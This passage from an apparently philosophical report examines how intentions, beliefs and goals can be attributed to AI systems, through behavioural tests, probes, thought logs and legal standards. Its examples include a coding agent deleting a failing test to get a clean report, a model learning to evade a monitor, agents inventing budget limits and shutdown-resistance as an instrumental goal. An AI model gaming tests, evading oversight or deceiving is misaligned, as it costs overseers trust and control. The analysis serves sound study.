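Ward and colleagues offer engineers a procedure, missing from all three accounts, for finding out which effects of an action a machine intended. It covers the intention with which an agent acts. In their informal version, an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would become "just as good for the agent" once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them,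 so she intended their growth.

Two invented robots illustrate this. Each is crossing an office and finds a router's cable in its way. It can unplug the router and go straight on, or walk round the cable. The building's alarm runs through the router, so unplugging the router also silences the alarm, and both robots' models of the office include this fact. The numbers below are utilities, which measure how good something is for the robot.

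| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging, apart from the silence | 10 | 7 |
| Walking round, apart from the silence | 8 | 8 |
| A silent alarm | 0 | 3 |
| Total for unplugging | 10 | 10 |
| Total for walking round | 8 | 8 |
| Total for walking round if the alarm is silent anyway | 8 | 11 |

Both robots unplug the router, because 10 is more than 8. Now suppose that the alarm is going to be silent whatever they do. Robot A still unplugs the router, by 10 to 8, but Robot B would walk round, by 11 to 10. Because only Robot B's choice changes, Robot B intended to silence the alarm, and for Robot A the silence was a side effect. Nobody could have told this from watching them, since they did the same thing with the same result.

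Robot B also shows why the exact wording matters. Guaranteeing the silence makes walking round better than unplugging, not just as good. In their mathematical version, Ward and colleagues therefore require only that the alternative be at least as good. Leaving out the parts that deal with chance, the condition for an action *a* and an outcome *o* is that there is an alternative *a′* such that

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

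where U is the agent's expected utility. For Robot A this would require 10 ≤ 8, which is false. For Robot B it requires 10 ≤ 11, which is true.

The condition needs refining for agents that act for several reasons at once. Suppose Robot C values unplugging the router at 9, walking round at 8 and silence at 3. It unplugs the router, by 12 to 8. If the alarm were going to be silent anyway, it would still unplug the router, by 12 to 11. The simple version of the condition therefore implies that it did not intend the silence, although the silence was worth more to it than the convenience. Ward and colleagues deal with this by letting a set of outcomes meet the condition together, as long as no smaller part of the set would meet it alone. If walking round were guaranteed to bring both the silence and whatever made unplugging worth 9, it would also come to 12. Neither guarantee is enough alone,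 so Robot C intended both outcomes. For Robot A, the convenience is enough by itself, so the silence remains a side effect.

The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. It intends all of these steps, because it could leave any of them out of its plan if that step were certain to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. AI safety researchers call such intended means instrumental goals, and the one that worries them most is resisting being switched off.

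Foreseen side effects are harder to classify in ordinary language than under the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the people inside intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. If Robot A knew about the alarm, then in this sense it silenced the alarm intentionally too. Some legal standards likewise treat as intentional the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intended. The definition identifies what an agent was aiming at, which is the right information for predicting what it will do next, but that doesn't mean everything else the agent did was an accident.

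It doesn't solve Davidson's problem either. It compares an action with the alternatives the agent could have chosen, so it assumes the agent chose the action. The climber didn't choose to loosen his grip, and comparing the loosening with other options would not reveal that.

### Looking for intentions in behaviour

We can't look up a real system's utilities in a table, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. With the two robots, we could disconnect the alarm beforehand, make sure the robots knew, and watch whether they still unplugged the router. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original definition for an agent that always does what is best for it, whatever the circumstances, and changes its behaviour only if that makes it strictly better off.

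An exact tie between options looks like an exception to this result. In one of their examples, a recommendation algorithm scores 1 if a viewer keeps watching and 0 if not. If the viewer were certain to keep watching anyway, any other content would be just as good, so the algorithm intended the viewer to keep watching. But an algorithm that switches content only to score higher would keep showing the same content, and an observer would miss the intention.

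The behavioural test gives a clear result for CoinRun, a video game in which a player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When they then placed the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, its reason for going there. A program trained on levels with coins in many different places did change its route when the coin moved, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin. Someone watching the first program during its training could reasonably have thought that it wanted the coin.

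Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They instructed it to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already contained the word "banana", it simply agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it still hinted at a tropical fruit that monkeys love. The apple case serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the name of any fruit.

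In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and advised against self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help. It is some evidence, but the added sentence also changed which advice was medically most useful, as well as guaranteeing that help would come. A reference book with separate entries for the two situations would also give different advice for each.

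In a third example, the test gives a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French text, which was a set of instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence was meant to hold one outcome fixed, but it changed something else.

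Woodward's conditions exclude changes of this kind because they affect the result by another route. We can disconnect an alarm in the robots' office without changing anything else there, but the usual way to guarantee an outcome with a language model is to mention it, which can affect the answer in many ways. Trying several wordings and using controls like the apple would help.

The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it leaves the heating off if we guarantee that the room will be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test applies to a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better a system can be described as a rational agent. The test is therefore good for identifying which outcome a system was aiming at, once we have grounds to think that it aims at anything. Those grounds have to come from elsewhere, and one place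 to look is inside the system.

### Plans inside a model

In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that will end with it. When they removed "rabbit" from the model's internal state while it was composing a rhyme, it wrote a line ending in "habit". A model that writes one token at a time can therefore represent a later token in its activations while it writes the earlier ones.

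A represented future word might be a forecast rather than an intention. Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. Both lists may contain the same words, but if they don't match what is in the basket, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the shopper's is in what he bought. The intervention suggests that "rabbit" worked more like the shopper's list, because changing the representation changed what the model wrote, whereas changing a mere forecast would have left the line as it was.

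This is a very small plan that lasts for one line, and the result doesn't show what the model would do if the chosen word stopped fitting halfway through. But it does refute the claim that a system which produces one word at a time cannot have settled on anything beyond the next word. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several other studies in which models select later outputs before generating the words in between.

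In their own experiment, the researchers gave a longer task to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal on a square grid by moving one square at a time. Each grid was shown in full as text, with the walls, the goal and the model's position marked. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. Because a standard search algorithm can find the best moves on such a grid, the researchers could check every step.

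The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors and did worst in mazes, at 66.6%. Rotating a grid by 90 degrees, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

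The model did less well when the researchers removed the door but left the key. It still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. A commitment of the kind Bratman describes should screen out such options, as Anna's did when she turned down breakfast. The model's commitment screened them out most of the time, but not reliably.

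The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. Their best probe classified around 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true locations, but it reconstructed the walls imprecisely. The model's moves fitted the reconstructed map fairly well. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the map. A belief and a goal would together produce this pattern, as when Jim walks to the kitchen for coffee that somebody has already poured away. Some of the agreement must be chance, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

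Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time, but because paths often continue straight, guessing the same direction five times would probably also beat random guessing. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, but it was worse at predicting five or more moves in a row. The map also became harder to read from the activations. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the task towards the next step.

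So far this is a correlation. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced activations with ones from grids where the goal or the model's position was different. Changing a single layer at the positions in the text where their probes had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. They could change its moves only by replacing activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. That is close to giving the model a different grid to read. The experiment provides weaker evidence of a goal than the rhyme does, although its task is much more like something an agent would be used for. The model behaves as though it has a goal and has some of the information a plan would need, but the experiment does not show that the map and plan found by the probes guide its moves.

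### Is sampling choosing?

Even a clearer result would not persuade those who think language models are the wrong kind of system to intend anything. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have states with original intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models meet neither condition, and that the randomness in their output does not change this.

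*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model can compute the probabilities of the next token without any randomness, and that separate software then draws a token at random from them. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "delete", 0.3 for "copy" and 0.1 for "stop". The software generates a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.72, and adds up the probabilities in order until the total exceeds it. The total is 0.6 after "delete" and 0.9 after "copy", so the software picks "copy". If the number had been 0.41, the agent would have deleted the file instead of copying it. Such a difference can grow, because each step an agent takes starts from the result of the last one.

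Keshet is right that the draw is not a choice. It selected copying because the number came up 0.72, not because copying was the better option. But developers can remove the draw by setting the software to take the most probable token every time, and the same model will then always do the same thing in the same circumstances. Removing the draw does not change whether the model chooses, so that must depend on how the model arrives at the probabilities.

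In the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues found that once the model had finished its written reasoning, it gave its move a probability close to 1, so the last random draw made little difference. Chance affected the move earlier, by influencing which considerations the model wrote down. Something similar may be true of people. Their decisions can depend on what happens to occur to them first, and we don't usually conclude from this that they have decided nothing.

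Keshet replies that a reasoning model comparing several answers selects one by its probability, its consistency or an external score, and does not recognise any of them as supported by reasons. On this view, the model may write that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking one in another conversation, unable to reconcile the two or to treat either as binding. Keshet adds that training teaches a model only statistical regularities in language, and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pre-training, but reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own answers, so training can shape what the model does as well as what it predicts.

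"Governed by statistical correlations" also describes a model at a level where we couldn't see whether it has reasons, much as "governed by electrochemical signals" does for a person. Keshet's argument ultimately depends on the claim that a model's states have only derived content. If so, a model may never be an appropriate target of blame. But derived content wouldn't rule out explaining a model's actions by what it was aiming at. A wrong map has only derived content, and it can still explain a navigation system's wrong directions. Keshet accepts that talk of beliefs and desires can be useful for prediction, but denies that this usefulness shows that a model has original intentionality or is the author of what it does.

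### Are the goals stable enough?

The inconsistent promises raise a separate problem, which doesn't depend on original content. If a model's aims vary with the wording of a request, it may have no aim steady enough to call an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to explaining language models by beliefs and desires.

They also give evidence for such explanations, although it does not address instability. Some of it comes from games, which they use to show that a system can act in complex ways just by producing text. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 offered more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a large task into smaller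 ones, write and test code in many files, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the code has an error, wants the tests to pass and intends to rewrite a function.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: a user supplies the agent's goal, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's dispositions come from a mix of training, standing instructions and requests with no clear order of priority. The first is not much of an objection, because employees also get many of their goals from other people and still intend to achieve them. The lack of memory comes from how developers have built certain agents. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, point to systems that keep memory between sessions, and argue that developers determine how much a system behaves like an intentional agent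 when they choose its memory, its tools and how far ahead it plans.

Chiappetta and Mahari propose to measure this by scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features and averaging the scores: purpose, foresight, acting on its own initiative, persistence over time, and consistency between means and ends. They say nobody has validated the measure yet. The averaging also seems to be a mistake, because a system with no stable purpose could score 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else. Its average of 3.2 would put it in the second-highest of their five levels, which they describe in terms of persistent pursuit of a goal. On any of the three philosophical accounts, a system that was not aiming at anything would have no intentions, whatever its other scores.

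The patchwork of dispositions is the most serious of the three complications, because it brings back the problem of instability. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers. A model might have one steady goal underneath its varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different conversations because it does not always say what it believes. This would explain the variation, but it could also explain almost any other variation, so it needs independent support. One could look for that support using Ward and colleagues' test, by finding a way to guarantee the user's approval and seeing whether the model's answers change.

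Goldstein and Levinstein's second suggestion is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, a model that wrote poems yesterday and is playing chess today has the goal of winning and no current interest in poetry. They don't commit to either suggestion, because they find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. They would like to see how far a model's strategy in a game survives changes to the prompt. If the second suggestion is right, it would be enough for explaining a particular incident, since an intention that lasts for one run can explain what the agent did in that run, as long as it stays the same throughout.

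## Attributing beliefs and goals from the outside

Jane explained Jim's walk to the kitchen without looking inside his head. She saw what he did, assumed he was reasonably sensible, and worked out what he must want and believe. Dennett argues that we can treat machines the same way, and that if the method predicts a machine's behaviour well enough, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs.

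### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer predicts its next move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation during a game. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and relies on how the program works. If the program searches six moves ahead and scores positions by counting pieces, a patient person could follow the same steps and arrive at the same move, as long as the machine isn't faulty.

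From the intentional stance, we treat the chess computer as an agent that wants to win, knows the rules and can see where the pieces are. If only one move saves its queen, we expect that move. We don't need to know anything about the program, and we would expect the same move from a different program on different hardware. But the method is less exact. We can't use it to predict which of several good moves the computer will choose, or that a program which looks six moves ahead will fall into a trap that takes seven.

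Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", and List (2025) starts from this definition in *Can AI systems have free will?*. The word "usefully" rules out objects such as lecterns. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to be there, but we already know that it will stay because it is heavy. Dennett is more lenient than Bennett about thermostats, which he places at the bottom of a scale that has people at the top.

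List worries that the definition makes agency seem to depend on the observer. He prefers to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Economists and historians have such reasons for viewing people as agents, because without appealing to beliefs and choices they would have to explain human behaviour much as physicists explain the drift of air molecules. Dennett could reply that the pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, as his example of the Martians and the stockbroker was meant to show. But the pattern might still have the wrong kind of cause.

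### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a tester types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the reply that comes next. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as an intelligent person. But Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because it only looks up replies and the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

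The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but an hour's conversation runs to thousands of tokens, so a list of all the sensible conversations would still be too long to store. Any real machine that converses this well must work out its replies in a way that needs less storage.

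I think — no.

If a tester asked whether it would rain and the machine printed those words, it would only be printing the next entry on its list, though the same words from a person would suggest that they had begun to answer and then reconsidered. To refute a definition of belief, Block only needs such a machine to be possible, so the reply about size doesn't save Dennett's definition. The reply does defend his method as a way of gathering evidence, because a real system that gives sensible answers to questions nobody anticipated can't be looking up its answers.

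*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which mostly don't. Mental imagery is a fairly deep concept. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they do well at tasks such as mentally rotating an object, and we say that they manage without images rather than that they have unusual ones. The paper treats belief and desire as shallow. Block's machine suggests that they can't be completely shallow, since the way it produces its replies is our reason for denying that it believes them.

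### Many pairs of belief and goal

Even if a system has beliefs and goals, its behaviour may not reveal which ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. An observer who knows only the action has to guess the beliefs and desires together.

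Suppose a company asks a coding agent to get a payment program ready for release. One test checks that the program rejects negative amounts. The test fails, and the agent deletes it. The agent may want the program to work correctly and believe that the test is out of date, because the company now records refunds as negative amounts. Or it may believe that the test is right, but want a report with no failures as quickly as possible. Either combination of belief and goal predicts the deletion.

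To separate the two explanations, the company could run the agent again on a copy of the project whose accounting rules state that a negative amount is always an error. An agent that wants a correct program should now repair the program and keep the test, while an agent that wants a clean report quickly should still delete the test. If the agent repairs the program, the second explanation fails in its simple form, but the agent might want a quick, clean report and also want to avoid getting caught. It might then take the detailed rules as a sign that somebody will check its work. The company could test this explanation with another run that keeps the same rules but includes clear evidence that nobody will check.

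Degrees of belief can trade off against strengths of desire in the same way. Suppose an agent inspects a file for a bug whenever

p × v > 5

where p is its degree of belief that the file contains a bug, v is the value it places on finding one, and 5 is the cost of looking. An agent with p = 0.9 and v = 10 will inspect the file, and so will one with p = 0.3 and v = 30, since the product is 9 in both cases. Now offer each agent a bet that costs 5 and pays 10 if there is a bug. The first should accept, because 0.9 × 10 is 9, and the second should refuse, because 0.3 × 10 is only 3. But this works only if we know that both agents value the payment at 10. We can measure what an agent believes only by assuming something about what it wants.

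Some of this uncertainty is harmless. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether he believes it is in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that he will have to ask a colleague to let him in.

A simple habit can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a belief does. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a habit.

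Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to conceal what it was doing, or it could have acquired a reflex for describing some people harshly. They expect the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

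### Why language models are harder than animals

We usually know roughly what animals want. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so a biologist who sees a fox digging can assume it is hungry and infer that it believes there is food underground. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models, we are unsure of the goals as well as the beliefs. The fact that training selected a model for reducing its prediction errors doesn't establish that the model wants to reduce them, since evolution selected animals for passing on their genes and we don't suppose that a fox thinks about its genes.

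The wording of a test can change a model's apparent beliefs and aims, or lead the model to treat the situation as fiction. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so we can't check its words against its actions, as we do when we catch people lying. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement to count as its belief.

Smith and colleagues give an example involving Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. A user asked it a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help him build a biological weapon and that a wrong one would ruin the project, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, and then frequently added that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter alone would suggest deception, but someone trying to deceive the user would hardly tell him so. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that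 the model was compromising between refusing and obeying the instruction about format, though they allow that it may have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress its usual disclaimer. Agents offer better evidence than chatbots because they also run programs and change files, and we can compare these actions with what they write.

### Propositional interpretability and thought logging

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes also using what happens inside a system. He defines propositional interpretability as explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour by its propositional attitudes. He argues that researchers need to identify whole propositions as well as concepts, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to identify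 the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that represents a certain group as often being refused loans might believe this or have it as a goal.

In 1973, Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out from behaviour alone what someone believes, wants and means. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the person. Nobody knows that much about a human being, but researchers can record all of a language model's weights and activations and rerun it under different conditions, so Chalmers considers the task much more realistic for AI.

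His practical goal is thought logging, or keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the payment agent would show why it deleted the test if it contained either the judgement that the test was out of date or the goal of producing a report without failures.

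A complete log of a system's attitudes would be endless, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France is also disposed to agree that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and the second half could be replaced with any other claim. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, which in a neural network would be in the activations, and leaving out those stored in the weights. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and identify the mechanism responsible. He assesses four existing methods for producing such a log.

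| Method | What it could add to a log | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which disrupts activations and then restores some of them to see which bring back the answer | The location of a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | It handles one chosen fact at a time, and has not so far covered goals |
| Probes | Whether the model represents a chosen proposition as true | Researchers must choose the proposition and know the right answers for training the probe, and it is unclear how to extend this to goals |
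| Sparse auto-encoders, which re-express activations so that only a few units are active at once | Concepts that nobody chose in advance, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | They mostly find concepts, and don't clearly distinguish goals from beliefs |
| Chain of thought | Whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | It may be false or incomplete, and is of little use for systems that don't reason this way |

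Causal tracing also tends to find fragile representations. Researchers have used it to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model even advises people to fly to Rome to see it. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Some newer probes come closer to providing what a log should contain. They identify a name and a country separately, then detect whether the model has bound them into a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. Still, of these methods, only reading the chain of thought readily provides goals, and it is also the most likely to provide false ones.

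### What a log might get wrong

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires could fit everything we know about an agent equally well. Better methods would not answer this objection. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty about translating an unknown language. If he was right, there may be no single correct log of an agent's beliefs and desires, and the entries will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

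The Othello research involves such choices. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that probes give very different results when researchers label the board by colour and when they label it relative to the player whose turn it is. The interpreter's choice isn't arbitrary, though, because whether one set of labels works much better than another is a fact about the model. Information about the inside of a system should rule out many interpretations that behaviour leaves open. Those that remain do little harm if they differ only as "in the bedroom" and "in a coat pocket" do, but they are a serious problem if on one interpretation the agent wanted a correct program and on another it wanted a clean report.

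A log could also leave out differences in mechanism that matter. Suppose two models both judge that 17 × 24 is 408, but one has memorised the answer and the other has multiplied the numbers. The same entry would describe both, but we could expect only the second model to get 17 × 25 right. Adding the mechanism to each entry, as Chalmers suggests, would help. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better, and defends propositional attitudes as one useful kind of explanation among several.

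Friedman and Duede make the more basic objection that methods for looking inside a model can't establish what its states are without studying behaviour. They use Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Both states guide what she says in court, and both have to fit with other things she says. But a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that finds "innocent" represented as true might have found either a belief or an acceptance.

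To tell belief from acceptance, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the system does. For example, the payment agent might treat the test as out of date in a trial version of the program but not in one that handles real money. If the evidence about refunds is the same in both, the agent was probably accepting the claim that the test is out of date rather than believing it. The two states might well differ internally, but researchers would need such behaviour to find out which was which.

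Some patterns in behaviour may have no single internal counterpart. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a separate search through possible moves. A regular opponent could still learn to expect them and exploit the pattern, but someone who looked only for an internal "discovered attack" feature would miss it.

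### Whose thoughts?

A thought log also has to describe a particular subject. This could be the trained model, one running instance with its own text and activations, or the character that the instance is playing, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use words like "believes" and "wants" of the character, as we do with a character in a novel, without assuming that the system has a mind like ours. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says that it has thought of an object. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different one. The character had an object in mind throughout, but which object it was may not have been determined until the chatbot named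 it. A reasoning model could avoid this by writing the object down in its chain of thought at the start.

Some of the strange things AI systems say make sense as role play. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a version of Claude ran a small vending business in the company's offices. Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The system could not have done this, but a character in a story could intend to.

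The paper makes two replies to the view that chatbots are merely playing roles. The practical reply is that readers of a novel easily remember that the characters aren't real, but companies design companion chatbots to make users forget that the chatbot's character isn't real either. The other reply is that role play normally requires a player. We can predict what an actor's character will do because the actor has real intentions about how to portray it. If a language model has no mental states, something else must explain why treating it as a character works so well.

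A model might piece together a plausible character from the human writing in its training data, without anyone intending the result. According to the paper, this explanation is convincing for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less convincing for current assistants, which keep a steady personality while they search the web, interpret a user's photographs and use other software. But a steady personality alone doesn't show that there is an actor behind the character, because training could have produced a single stable character and nothing else.

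Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether a model is only playing a role by telling it that it can stop. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from a benchmark called MASK, in which it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. The model assured the President that every document was secure, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. After prompts from this benchmark, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. When a prompt stated that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement may have changed what the model believed about itself, whereas the secret service prompt only gave it a role to play.

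The false assurance to the President was therefore probably the character's lie and not an attempt by the model to deceive anyone. This distinction is less reassuring for an agent with tools, because an agent playing a thief will really move the money if the software carries out its commands. To explain that action, we would need to know what the running instance represented and was aiming at, including whether it took the bank to be real.

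### Intent without a mind

Courts often have to decide what someone intended without settling what went on in that person's mind. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can do the same with AI systems. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds apart from those of the people in them.

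Gervais and Nay separate three matters that they think people confuse: whether an AI system is a legal person, whether the law should treat its conduct as intentional, and how to compensate people for harm. They answer no to the first. For the second, they propose that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system chose its own means
- whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles
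- whether its design led people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was

An AI system's conduct might count as intentional in one area of law but not in another, such as in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Responsibility stays with people and companies in either case. If a firm lets an AI system negotiate on its behalf, the firm may have to honour terms it never foresaw, as it would if an employee had agreed to them.

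Gervais and Nay support the second factor with an experiment in which an agent had to build a working server while files became corrupted and software went missing. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective. In another experiment, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences and made up budget limits to get better terms without being told to. Gervais and Nay disclose that the coding agent Claude Code designed and ran both experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering, so the results need an independent check.

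The factor about explanation shows how much this legal notion differs from intention as Anscombe or Bratman understood it. People's inability to explain what a system did is not evidence that the system acted on purpose, but it may be a good reason to stop a company from escaping liability because nobody understands its product. A court could therefore find that a system's conduct was intentional without learning anything about what the system was trying to do.

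Gervais and Nay stop at criminal law, where they refuse to attribute a guilty mind to the AI system itself, because punishment makes sense only for something we can meaningfully blame and sanction. They would have prosecutors ask instead whether the people who released the system knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Evidence that agents persist despite obstacles, or make things up when they negotiate, then counts against the people who deployed them, because those people can less easily claim that they had no idea what such a system might do.

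## When a stated reason is the real reason

A court can decide how to treat an AI system's conduct without finding out what caused it, but someone who relies on an agent's own explanation needs to know whether the stated reason caused the action. The coding agent that deleted a failing test might write that the test was out of date. Even if that was true, and the agent's activations represented it as true, something else could have caused the deletion.

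### Having a reason and acting for it

The distinction comes from a 1963 essay that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Suppose a man wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help, but goes to the gym only to see a friend. He has a reason to exercise but does not exercise for that reason. On Davidson's account, he would be exercising for that reason only if his want and belief caused him to exercise. Davidson calls any explanation by the agent's reason a "rationalization", without implying that the reason is false. In this report, a rationalisation is a plausible reason that did not produce the act it is meant to explain.

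When Davidson wrote, many philosophers denied that reasons could be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, as a spark is from a fire, but that we can't describe what someone did on purpose without referring to the reason. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causes and effects are events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but that doesn't mean the fire had no cause. Similarly, calling an injury a burn describes it by its cause, but the injury and its cause are still distinct.

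Davidson also challenged his opponents to say what else the "because" could mean. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that some of them have done so, but offers another argument for the causal view. People often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions.

This argument doesn't apply to explanations that a language model writes after acting, because the model may have composed them to fit what it did, as in the sugar cube case.

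### A program that answered from its record

In SHRDLU, an early program that Terry Winograd built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970, the stated reason was reliably the real one. A user typed commands and questions in English, and the program moved toy blocks with a simulated arm on a screen. Winograd (1971) credited it with "a simple model of its own mentality" in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*.

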